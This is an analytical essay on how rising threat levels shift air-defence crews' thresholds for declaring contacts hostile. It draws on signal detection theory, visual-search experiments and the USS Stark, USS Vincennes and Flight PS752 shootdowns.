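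Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The crew chooses a decision threshold and declares every contact above it hostile. An attacker above the threshold is a hit, and one below it is a miss. An innocent aircraft above the threshold is a false alarm, a term that in this theory covers both a misclassified airliner and a warning when nothing is there. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Only better sensors or more skilful operators can reduce both at once, by moving the curves apart.

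### The best threshold

A score's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an attacker is to produce that score than an innocent aircraft is. The crew multiplies this ratio by the odds that the contact was hostile before seeing the score to get the new odds. If one aircraft in 10,000 is hostile, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. A score with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 9,999, or a chance of about 0.2%.

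The crew should declare a contact hostile when the expected cost of letting an attacker through exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. That is so when the likelihood ratio is greater than:

(chance of no attack ÷ chance of attack) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Both chances are the ones that apply before the crew looks at the score, and the formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing.

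In an invented example, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for innocent aircraft and 3 for attackers. The likelihood ratio of attacker to innocent at a score x is then e^(3x − 4.5). A miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

On a quiet day, one contact in 10,000 is hostile. The formula gives 9,999 × 1/10, so the evidence must be about 1,000 times more likely to come from an attacker than from an innocent aircraft, which corresponds to a score of 3.80. Only about 0.007% of innocent aircraft score that high, but this threshold also misses 79% of attackers. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but attackers are so rare that the extra false alarms would do more harm than the extra detections would prevent.

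On a tense day, the crew believes that one contact in 100 is hostile. The formula now gives 99 × 1/10, or about 10, and the threshold drops to a score of 2.26. The crew catches 77% of attackers and declares about 1.2% of innocent aircraft hostile. The false-alarm rate is about 160 times higher than before, although the radar and the aircraft have not changed.

Suppose a charter flight with a faulty transponder scores 2.5, which has a likelihood ratio of 20. The crew should put the chance that it is hostile at 0.2% on the quiet day and 17% on the tense day. On both days, the crew follows the best rule given the assumed harm from each kind of error, which is to declare a contact hostile whenever that chance exceeds about 9%. On the tense day, it would therefore declare the charter flight hostile even though it believed, correctly given its information, that the flight was probably innocent.

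### When the lower threshold is right

Lowering the threshold is the rational response if the tension is real. The table shows what would happen to a million contacts in the example, counting each false alarm as 1 unit of harm and each miss as 10.

| True share of hostile contacts | Threshold set for 1 in 10,000 | Threshold set for 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 21 of 100 attackers caught, 72 false alarms, total cost about 860 | 77 of 100 attackers caught, 11,800 false alarms, total cost about 12,000 |
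| 1 in 100 | 2,100 of 10,000 attackers caught, 71 false alarms, total cost about 79,000 | 7,700 of 10,000 attackers caught, 11,700 false alarms, total cost about 35,000 |

If the danger has grown, a crew that keeps its quiet-day threshold more than doubles the total harm from misses and false alarms. Refusing ever to loosen the rules is therefore not a safe choice, because it leads to more misses. But if the danger has not grown, lowering the threshold makes the total harm about fourteen times greater, and over 99% of the alarms are false.

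Better sensors make the threshold matter less. If the curves were five standard deviations apart instead of three, the same change in belief would raise the false-alarm rate about 30-fold, and the crew would catch 87% of attackers even on the quiet day.

### From alarms to firing

Suppose that 5% of alarms lead to firing on the quiet day, because a higher headquarters checks the rest in time, and that 50% do on the tense day, because the crew has wider authority. This change alone would multiply the number of innocent aircraft fired on by 10. The lower threshold already produces about 160 times as many false alarms, so together the two changes would multiply the number fired on by about 1,600. Out of a million innocent aircraft, the crew would fire on about 4 on the quiet day and 5,900 on the tense one.

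The exact figure depends on the invented numbers, and the calculation leaves out factors that could lower it. A crew might examine its weaker alarms more carefully before firing, and then fewer than half of the additional false alarms would end in a shot. A false alarm also does more damage when it leads to firing, which is a reason to raise the threshold. If that damage made a false alarm as harmful as a miss, only about 0.12% of innocent aircraft would set off an alarm at the best tense-day threshold, instead of 1.2%. But a correct alarm prevents more harm when it leads to firing than when it leads to a telephone call, so the harm from both errors may rise together and leave the best threshold unchanged.

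### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation requires the crew's starting belief to be independent of the evidence it is about to weigh. But the contact on the screen may be the reason the threat level went up. If the crew starts from the higher threat level and then weighs the same contact, it counts that evidence twice.

In the example, the charter flight's score should raise the chance that it is hostile to 0.2%. If the crew counts that score twice, it will estimate the chance at 4%. If three command posts pass on the same report and the crew treats each copy as an independent sighting, it will estimate the chance at 45% without any new evidence, far above the 9% at which it should declare the flight hostile.

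An officer who treated SAC's and the Pentagon's screens as separate confirmations on 3 June 1980 would have made this mistake, because one failing chip had corrupted both. It would be harder to notice in a system that showed only a single threat level, because the crew could not tell from a colour or a number which reports went into it.

### Do people shift their thresholds?

People may not follow the formula. Psychologists have tested this mainly with visual search tasks, in which volunteers report whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. The experimenters vary the target's prevalence, which is the share of images that contain one.

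In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the prevalence of targets from 50% to 1%, and the share that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Targets are similarly rare on a quiet day. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested the opposite case by putting a target in 98% of simulated bags. False alarms rose, and people took much longer to report that a bag was clean. In another experiment, the prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. People's thresholds for reporting a target shifted with it, while their sensitivity stayed the same.

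*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People demanded more evidence when targets were rare, and the shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological effect. Sensitivity changed by 0.13 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. The analysis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the necessary data were missing.

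Real attacks are far rarer than the targets in these studies, which mostly appeared in 2 to 5% of images in the low-prevalence condition. The best evidence on very rare targets comes from an airport-screening game whose players searched for 78 illegal items over millions of trials. Mitroff and Biggs found in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that errors were especially common for the rarest items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time.

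Some experiments suggest that a mistaken belief about how common targets are can have the same effect as a real change in prevalence, which is important for false alarms. In a study by Schwark and colleagues that Caruso and colleagues describe, the experimenters told people that they had missed targets when they had correctly reported none. People then lowered their thresholds for reporting a target, although targets were as rare as before. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated breast-screening task, and people became too ready to report cancer. In *Prevalence based decisions undermine visual search* (2013), people doing a difficult search reported targets more quickly when they expected many. A similar pattern appeared in an experiment with no targets, so when the evidence was poor, people were partly reporting their expectations.

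Other findings complicate this account. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people miss rare targets because they stop paying attention, not because they demand more evidence. If so, a higher threat level could make a crew more alert and reduce misses without causing more false alarms. Mind wandering cannot easily explain why Wolfe and Van Wert's volunteers saw weapons in clean bags when weapons were common, but it may account for some of the misses. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* studied a task without separate trials, which is closer to watching a radar screen. People missed more of the rarer targets, but the target rate did not change the number of false alarms.

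The shift also depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) compared searches in which 80% or 20% of trials contained a target. The 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, as usual, but prevalence had no reliable effect on misses among the 98 who received none. In some classification tasks without feedback, the effect reverses. When David Levari and colleagues made threatening faces less common, people began to call milder faces threatening.

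During a long peace, a military crew gets plenty of feedback about innocent aircraft, which pass overhead and land, and almost none about attacks. This should raise its threshold for judging an aircraft hostile. In a sudden crisis, the crew usually learns of the danger from a briefing or an order before it has seen any attack. The false-feedback experiments suggest that such information can shift a threshold by itself, but they tested volunteers searching images, not armed crews.

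### Stress as a separate cause

Tension may also alter judgement through fear, even if a person's estimate of the danger stays the same. In several earlier experiments, volunteers decided whether to shoot at figures on a screen while under threat of electric shocks. They hit more enemies but also shot more friends, as would be expected if the threat lowered their threshold for shooting.

Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, did not find this among 79 American soldiers. As figures walked towards them in a virtual town, the soldiers had to tell friend from enemy by camouflage pattern. The experimenters blended the two patterns so that some figures were easy to identify and others were a 51%–49% mix. Mistakes triggered a shock from a belt around the torso in one session and a harmless vibration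 in the other. The threat of a shock changed how quickly the soldiers decided and how confident they felt, but not their sensitivity or their threshold for shooting. They were more ready to shoot when the patterns were hard to tell apart, whether or not they faced a shock.

The experiment was a weak test of combat stress. The soldiers' heart rates rose, but they did not report feeling more anxious or show the slower hormonal response that accompanies strong stress. They also received a shock for either kind of mistake, shooting a friend or letting an enemy pass. If both errors become worse by the same amount, the ratio between their harms moves closer to one or stays the same, which gives soldiers no specific reason to fire more readily. The consequences are different for a crew that fears an incoming missile, because a miss may kill everyone aboard, while a false alarm kills strangers.

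The setting alone can also lead people to assume that someone is dangerous. In *What I don’t know can hurt you*, participants read about an unidentified bystander near an enemy target in a war zone and judged whether to bomb the target. They were more likely to assume that the bystander was an enemy than a civilian. Because they were ordinary people reading a story, this shows a common assumption, not how trained officers decide.

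### What naval officers look at

The US Navy studied trained officers in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which began after two opposite errors in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark failed to recognise an attacking Iraqi aircraft, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner after its crew had come to expect a fighter. The official inquiry blamed stress for much of the Vincennes crew's confusion, but Dotterway (1992) argued in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* that stress had played a smaller part.

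TADMUS researchers gave officers in simulated combat centres contacts that were hard to classify. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the existing displays served even experienced officers poorly in tense peacekeeping scenarios close to shore. The programme built a new display that listed the evidence for and against each contact's current classification, and also trained teams to exchange information and review their own mistakes.

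*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a planned final experiment comparing eight six-person teams using standard simulated equipment with eight that also had the new display and training. Each team would work through four 30-minute scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. The rules of engagement required a team to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but in narrow waters a hostile aircraft could often release its weapons before leaving that airspace. This was a recurring difficulty in the scenarios, and less experienced students often handled it badly.

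Johnston and colleagues report that both the display and the training had improved performance in earlier tests. This is good evidence that better displays and training can help teams under pressure. But the tests varied the teams' equipment and training, not the threat level, so they are poor evidence on whether pressure lowers the threshold.

Later research that grew out of the programme looked more closely at individual judgements. Liebhaber and Feher, in *Air Threat Assessment*, summarise a series of studies of American naval personnel with an average of three and a half years of air-defence experience at sea. The participants had 18 kinds of information about each aircraft but typically used between 6 and 13. Six of them carried the most weight, in this order:

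1. where the aircraft came from
2. its IFF response
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. distance from a commercial air route
6. the signature of its radar.

Participants began with an idea of what the aircraft was, such as an airliner or a tactical military aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher call this a template. The template determined which cues participants checked, what values they expected and how threatening the aircraft seemed at the start. Each new piece of data then moved the threat rating up or down. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 500 knots added nine times as much to the rating as 250 knots did. An unexpected value for one of the six main cues was often enough to change the rating.

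There was no evidence that anyone abandoned a template when the data contradicted it. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, participants supplied an explanation that reconciled the data with their original idea. An airliner flying too low might have an engine problem, or a fighter flying slowly might be trying to look harmless. Such explanations are sometimes correct, but they also let people keep an early mistake despite evidence that should have corrected it.

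The threat level could affect this process in two ways. An intelligence report that an attack is expected is among the most important cues, and it would make every aircraft that arrives while the report is current seem more threatening. A crew that expects an attack might also start from the template of a military aircraft instead of an airliner. This is plausible, but Liebhaber and Feher did not study why people chose one template over another. If both happened, the same warning would be counted twice, first in the choice of template and again as a cue.

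Some of the remedies that Liebhaber and Feher collected from officers and earlier research address this problem. A display could show how common a behaviour is among harmless aircraft, and let the operator compare rival explanations and see the raw data behind a rating. Officers also preferred the words "high", "medium" and "low" to a numerical threat rating, because a number made the judgement look more precise than it was.

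### When people stop believing alarms

Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect to tension, because people learn to discount alarms. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) describes how three intruders, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee in July 2012. They set off an alarm, but the guards ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms a month. Officers inside the uranium storage building heard the intruders hammering on the wall and took them for maintenance workers.

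People in other fields also discount alarms. When a heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in 2010, ten nurses on duty could not recall hearing the alarms that had sounded as the patient's heart slowed over 20 minutes. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the crew had kept a flammable gas alarm inhibited for a year so that false alarms would not wake people at night. Investigators examined these cases because something had gone wrong, so they show that discounting alarms can be fatal but not how often it is.

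*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) shows why even a good detector invites this reaction. In its invented example, a cargo scanner detects 90% of bombs and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless items. If about 1% of items contain a bomb, the scanner raises 90 true alarms and 500 false ones for roughly every 10,000 items, so only 15% of its alarms are true. The scanner can therefore look excellent to its developer even though most of the alarms its operator sees are false.

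Her solution is to send those 590 items to a second, more accurate scanner. In the example, 78% of the final alarms are then true, and the two scanners together still catch 88% of the bombs. NORAD similarly checked satellite warnings against radar. But a second check takes time, and a force that skips it during a crisis acts on the first detector alone, when that detector's threshold may be at its lowest.

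Discounting alarms could limit the damage from a threshold that is too low, but raising the threshold works much better. In the air-defence example, a crew on the tense-day threshold could cut its false responses to the quiet-day level by responding to only about one alarm in 160, chosen at random. It would then respond to fewer than 0.5% of attackers. The quiet-day threshold produces the same number of false responses but catches 21% of attackers, because it screens out only the weakest signals. Real crews do not ignore alarms entirely at random, but the guards at Y-12 dismissed a real intrusion along with the false alarms.

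Distrust may not last into a crisis either. A crew acquires it over months of uneventful alarms, and news of an attack nearby gives them a reason to think the next alarm will be different. Petrov's doubt survived a tense month, but one officer's judgement cannot show how often that happens. The visual search experiments changed how often targets appeared, and Dillon and colleagues' cases took place in quiet conditions. Neither shows how a crew long used to false alarms would respond to another alarm after the threat level had risen.

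## Rules on hostile intent: the Vincennes and Flight PS752

The crew of the American frigate USS Stark had learned to treat Iraqi warplanes as routine. Iraq and Iran had been at war since 1980, and by 1987 both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. Iraqi pilots had flown about 330 missions against shipping in nine months without attacking an American warship. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi pilot fired two missiles at the Stark, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors.

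### The miss that changed the rules

The crew had known of the aircraft for about an hour. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for naval officers, the aircraft's radar locked on to the ship seven minutes before the first missile struck. A minute later, an operator asked for permission to send the standard radio warning, and the officer on watch told him to wait. The pilot then turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed for two minutes. An operator had silenced the alarm for incoming missiles because it went off too easily. By the time the crew first radioed the aircraft, the pilot was firing his second missile.

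The Navy's investigators concluded that the existing rules of engagement would have let the captain warn the aircraft and, if it kept coming, fire first. But authority "does not equal expectation," as the U.S. Naval Institute account puts it, and his superiors had worried more about mines and about the embarrassment of shooting down a friendly Iraqi aircraft.

After the attack, American commanders revised the rules. They emphasised that captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had a clear duty to protect their ships. In September 1987 they also warned airlines that an aircraft might be at risk if it failed to answer a warship or flew in a threatening way.

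Colonel Hays Parks, an Army lawyer who had worked on rules of engagement for more than a decade, discussed the change in a 1989 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. He regarded the Stark as a failure to follow procedures rather than a failure of the rules, but thought the attack, which killed 37 sailors, had affected how officers interpreted their authority. The written rules may therefore have changed less than captains' sense of what their superiors wanted.

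### Hostile act and hostile intent

A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent attack, which a commander must infer from the other side's actions. Parks gives examples of both from a confrontation with Libya in August 1981. Two Libyan fighters fired at American F-14s over the Gulf of Sidra, which was a hostile act, and the Americans shot them down. A Libyan missile boat with one of its missile doors open was also within range of an American destroyer. Parks considers this hostile intent and argues that the destroyer could lawfully have fired. The destroyer held fire, and the boat closed the door and left.

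It is clear when an opponent has fired first, but Parks argues that nobody can define hostile intent as clearly, because too much depends on the setting, including the level of tension and the opponent's record. The right of self-defence is formally the same at every threat level, but the judgement that triggers it varies. A captain may see the same approach as a nuisance one week and as the start of an attack the next.

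Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry into the Vincennes shootdown. Its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), sets out the rules in force in the Gulf. A captain had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and firing, unless it had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. A captain who believed an aircraft was about to attack could therefore fire without knowing what it was.

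Two standing instructions made that belief easier to reach. One required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The other, dating from before the attack on the Stark, described a suicide attack as the most serious threat and said the attacker would probably appear to be operating normally until the last moment. Under that instruction, flying like an airliner was only weak evidence that an aircraft was harmless.

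American ships' authority to fire widened again in the spring of 1988. On 18 April, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in retaliation for a mine that had damaged an American frigate, and sank or crippled several Iranian vessels in the fighting that followed. *The Fog of War*, by the Navy's chief historian (Cox, 2018), recounts that President Reagan then authorised American ships to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant ships. Previously they could manoeuvre aggressively to deter such an attack, but could fire only in self-defence or when they perceived hostile intent towards an American ship. They still could not retaliate once an attack was over. The new authority did not concern aircraft, but it gave American captains more reason to approach Iranian gunboats.

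### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes reached the Gulf at the end of May. It carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers able to track hundreds of contacts and direct missiles at them. Intelligence officers had warned of a possible Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield on the Strait of Hormuz that served both airliners and military aircraft. The F-14 was built for air combat. American officers thought Iran might have adapted some to attack ships, but they had no intelligence showing that it had done so.

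On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were challenging merchant ships near the strait. The cruiser's helicopter went to watch them, and one boat fired a machine-gun burst ahead of it. Captain Will Rogers took the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery north at high speed, asked permission to engage the boats and opened fire at 9:43, ship's time. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with 290 people aboard. The Airbus was 27 minutes late, and the control tower had not told its pilot about the battle beneath his route.

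The table compares the data on the cruiser's tapes with what the crew did. Ranges are in nautical miles.

| Ship's time | Data recorded by Aegis | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 miles away, over the runway at 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
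| 9:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers decides to wait |
| 9:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | Soon afterwards, a petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 9:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, about 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 9:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Everyone aboard the airliner died. It had climbed steadily, stayed inside its airway and transmitted the correct civilian code throughout the flight.

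### How an airliner became an F-14

Aircraft answer IFF queries in several modes. Mode II is military, while airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III. The Airbus answered only in Mode III, but the identification supervisor also saw a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The equipment did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, and he had left his query pointed at the airfield for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the Mode II reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground, carried unusually far by the weather.

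A sailor checked the airline timetable but found no matching flight, which Cox attributes to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. One officer stood up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up.

The crew also treated the pilot's silence as evidence of hostile intent. They sent about ten warnings on two emergency frequencies, most of them on the military one. Headquarters had told newly arrived ships that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency. The ship had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and retuning it to air traffic control could take an hour. The warnings mostly gave a course, speed and position, so each pilot had to work out whether they referred to him. The Navy itself said only one warning was unmistakable, according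 to a later U.S. Naval Institute case study. The frigate USS Sides sent it 40 seconds before the cruiser fired its missiles. The pilot was climbing out of a busy airport and talking to controllers, and may never have listened to the civilian emergency frequency.

Both ships could also aim fire-control radar at an aircraft as a warning. An Iranian fighter pilot would have noticed the radar and usually turned for home, but an airliner had no equipment to detect it. An innocent airliner would therefore not have reacted to the warnings or the radar.

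### The descent that never happened

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The range and altitude that Rogers heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed data to the ship's decision-makers, began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing steadily. He repeated the report at every opportunity and was shouting by the end.

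Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit. The petty officer believed that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft would be expected to dive. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, accepted this as the most reasonable explanation and quoted the specialists' view that "the mind may reject incongruent data". Parks compares the case with a 1939 incident in which British Spitfire pilots, expecting German fighters, shot down British Hurricanes at close range.

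The officers in Liebhaber and Feher's study explained away unexpected values they had seen, whereas the petty officer reported a value that was not on his screen. Fogarty also considered simpler explanations, including that the petty officer had confused range with altitude. Both numbers appeared on his console, and the range really was falling.

Rogers blamed a mix-up over track numbers. The Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, while the Sides, which shared data with it, used 4131. Aegis matched both numbers to the same aircraft and kept 4131 without alerting anyone. Another ship then gave the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Rogers told Dotterway that when he asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in that number and read out the A-6's data.

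The tapes give some support to this account. At 9:52, a console on the Vincennes displayed track 4474 for five seconds, showing an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Several sailors later remembered the airliner's speed as about 445 or 450 knots, when it had been about 380. But one brief look at the wrong aircraft does not easily explain why the petty officer was still reporting a descent two minutes later. The two explanations are compatible if the wrong data gave him the idea that the airliner was descending and his expectations sustained it, which may be what happened.

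The sailors' memories may also be unreliable. Several recalled that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but the tapes show it passing that height about half a minute after the missile struck, as the wreckage fell.

### What Aegis showed and what people did

Aegis measured the airliner's position, course, speed and altitude correctly, and its main computer never recorded a military code for the plane. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone.

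The displays made this information hard to use. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, which had to be read as numbers on a smaller console. Nothing indicated whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. One screen showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, drawn slightly to one side of its true centre. Rogers found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline, although it was well within the airway.

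Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and people made every important classification that morning. They connected the military code to the airliner, called it an F-14 and reported that it was descending. Firing also needed human approval. The controls were not easy to use, and the officer who had to release the missiles pressed the wrong buttons several times before finding the right sequence.

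That officer was inexperienced. Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and put a less qualified one in the vacated position. The better officer, who was also talking to headquarters by radio, accepted the petty officer's reports without looking at the console in front of him, which showed the aircraft climbing. In Crist's view, the rearrangement had removed a second check on the information reaching Rogers.

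Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from Bahrain, agreed that the Vincennes could engage but ordered it to warn the aircraft first. He relied on the cruiser's report that the aircraft was an F-14 and had no live data to check it, so his approval added no independent evidence.

### The view from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the cruiser. Its captain, David Carlson, also heard that the contact was an F-14 and got no answer from it, but he judged that it was not a threat. He later explained to the U.S. Naval Institute that the aircraft was climbing, was slow for an attacker and was not using its radar. It was also well within range of his missiles, and no F-14 was known to have attacked a ship.

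Cox writes that Carlson thought the aircraft was an airliner. But by Carlson's own account, he still believed it was an F-14, and his specialists recognised the civilian code only as the missiles were leaving the Vincennes. His version matters because he accepted the same wrong identification as the cruiser's crew but, judging intent separately, did not conclude that the aircraft was attacking.

Comparing the two ships gives an imperfect natural experiment on the effect of being in a fight. They were working under the same rules and the same intelligence warnings, but the aircraft was flying almost directly at the Vincennes, while its course would take it past the Sides. Carlson told investigators that this was one of his reasons for not considering it a threat. No one had told him that it was descending, either.

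Carlson was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he would fire. He was the only person outside the Vincennes whose objection might have stopped Rogers, but he did not object. He assumed that the crew of the more advanced ship, a cruiser with Aegis and an intelligence team aboard, must know something that he did not.

### Was the captain's decision reasonable?

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given what his crew told him, the time available and his belief that the ship was in danger. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended him more strongly. Crowe argued that an unidentified aircraft had taken off from a military airfield during a battle, flown straight at the ship and ignored every warning, and that Rogers had learned of it less than five minutes before he had to decide. Crowe wrote that Rogers had reason to suspect the aircraft was supporting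 the gunboats and never received proof that it was not.

Crowe doubted that the errors had changed the outcome. Without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have remained an unidentified contact that the crew assumed was hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe also thought the reports of a descent were unlikely to have settled the matter. Crist agreed that the decision to fire was correct given the information Rogers had, but he thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal.

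If Crowe was right, this defence of Rogers also shows that the rules were flawed. An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas during a battle was labelled an assumed enemy from the start, and its pilot had to disprove this by answering a radio call he might not hear. Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that applied this label to every aircraft from Iran, but Fogarty recommended no changes to the rules of engagement themselves.

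The critics focus on how the ship came to be in a battle. According to the U.S. Naval Institute case study, the helicopter had flown closer to the gunboats than its orders allowed. The two American ships had crossed into Iranian territorial waters by the time Rogers received permission to fire, at 9:41. Computer records that Crowe described to Congress in 1992 show the boats turning towards the cruiser at 9:42. The public version of the inquiry omitted both the crossing and the time of the turn. In 1988 Crowe told reporters that the Vincennes was in international waters, and he later admitted that this was wrong.

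Carlson saw no reason for an air-defence cruiser to chase small boats. He argued that Rogers did not need to ask for permission to fire if the boats were an immediate danger, and could have left them alone otherwise. Rogers said he had headed north to protect his helicopter, and that he had been trained to ask for permission.

The defence is persuasive about the last minute, when Rogers could reasonably have believed from the reports he had that an attack was seconds away. He had already let the aircraft come well inside the 20 miles at which he had said he would fire. The defence is much weaker about the preceding half hour, because his own choices had helped cause the battle that made the airliner look threatening and left him so little attention for it.

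No officer suffered a lasting penalty. Crist issued an administrative censure to one officer, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it. The U.S. Department of Defense removed the officer's name from the released papers.

### What the threat level changed

The threat level affected both how the Vincennes crew classified the aircraft and whether Rogers was permitted to fire. The crew expected F-14s and an attack that weekend, so they found a single stray code convincing. The emphasis on hostile intent then let Rogers fire without the positive identification that the rules otherwise required. Nobody can say how much each effect contributed, but Carlson's decision shows that the wrong label did not make firing inevitable.

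The shootdown did not lead to a wider battle. According to Cox, Iranian commanders ordered the gunboats to break off and search for survivors. Iranian fighters circled the wreckage later that morning but did not attack. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a United Nations ceasefire plan for its war with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed by convincing Iran's leaders that the United States was entering the war. Some investigators suspected that Iran had sponsored the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 that December as revenge, but a court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer, and nobody has proved that Iran was involved.

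Before the error, a burst of machine-gun fire had escalated into a naval battle within half an hour, and the battle shaped how the crew saw the next aircraft to take off. The Navy's response to an earlier missed attack had also made a false alarm more likely to end in a missile launch.

### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qasem Soleimani five days earlier. Iranian commanders expected a counterattack and put their air defences on high alert. About four hours later, a Revolutionary Guard missile crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died.

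Iran's civil aviation investigators described what happened in their final report of March 2021, relying on the armed forces for details of the launch. The crew operated a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. They did not realign it properly after moving it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, but to the crew it seemed to be approaching Tehran from the southwest.

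The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The Iranian procedure did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the centre and had received no order. He fired anyway, and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

This rule was safer than the American practice of leaving a cut-off battery under its last weapons control status. A crew that lost its link should have waited. But the equipment allowed the crew to launch without anyone else's consent, so the rule protected the airliner only if they obeyed it. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' missile and air-defence forces, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. Commanders had already warned units that such missiles might be on the way.

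A misaligned launcher would get a target's direction wrong, but that does not fully explain the mistake. The radar also measures height and speed, and a target climbing at about 275 knots is a poor match for a cruise missile. Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents on the flight, appointed a forensic team that reported in June 2021. The team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated and concluded that the operator had probably acted on his own. It also found that Iran had not credibly explained how and why he fired, and it held senior officials responsible for the conditions that made the mistake possible. The team had no access to the crew or the launcher, so it could not test Iran's account directly.

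Iranian officials kept civilian flights going even though they had considered the risk that an air-defence crew would misidentify an airliner. As a precaution, they required military clearance before each departing aircraft started its engines. Flight PS752 had that clearance, and several airliners had left safely earlier that morning. But the precaution worked only if every missile crew could match the cleared flight to the aircraft on its screen. The crew that shot down PS752 saw the aircraft in the wrong place and could not reach the people who knew what it was. Closing the airspace for a few hours would have protected the passengers even if the crew had made the same mistakes. American regulators had barred their own airlines from Iranian airspace about two and a half hours before the flight took off.

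The high alert probably affected the classification, since the crew had been told to expect cruise missiles. It also put a loaded launcher near a busy airport, with a crew who believed they had seconds to act. If Iran's account is correct, the alert did not widen the operator's formal permission to fire without contacting command. A higher alert level can therefore make an unauthorised launch more likely even when the written rule is strict.

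Neither country launched another attack in response to the shootdown. The Iranian crew had mistaken the airliner for an American counterattack, but they destroyed it over Iran's own territory, so American commanders had no attack on their forces to answer. By then neither government wanted another exchange, and President Donald Trump announced later that day that Iran appeared to be standing down. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it, and protests broke out in Iranian cities.

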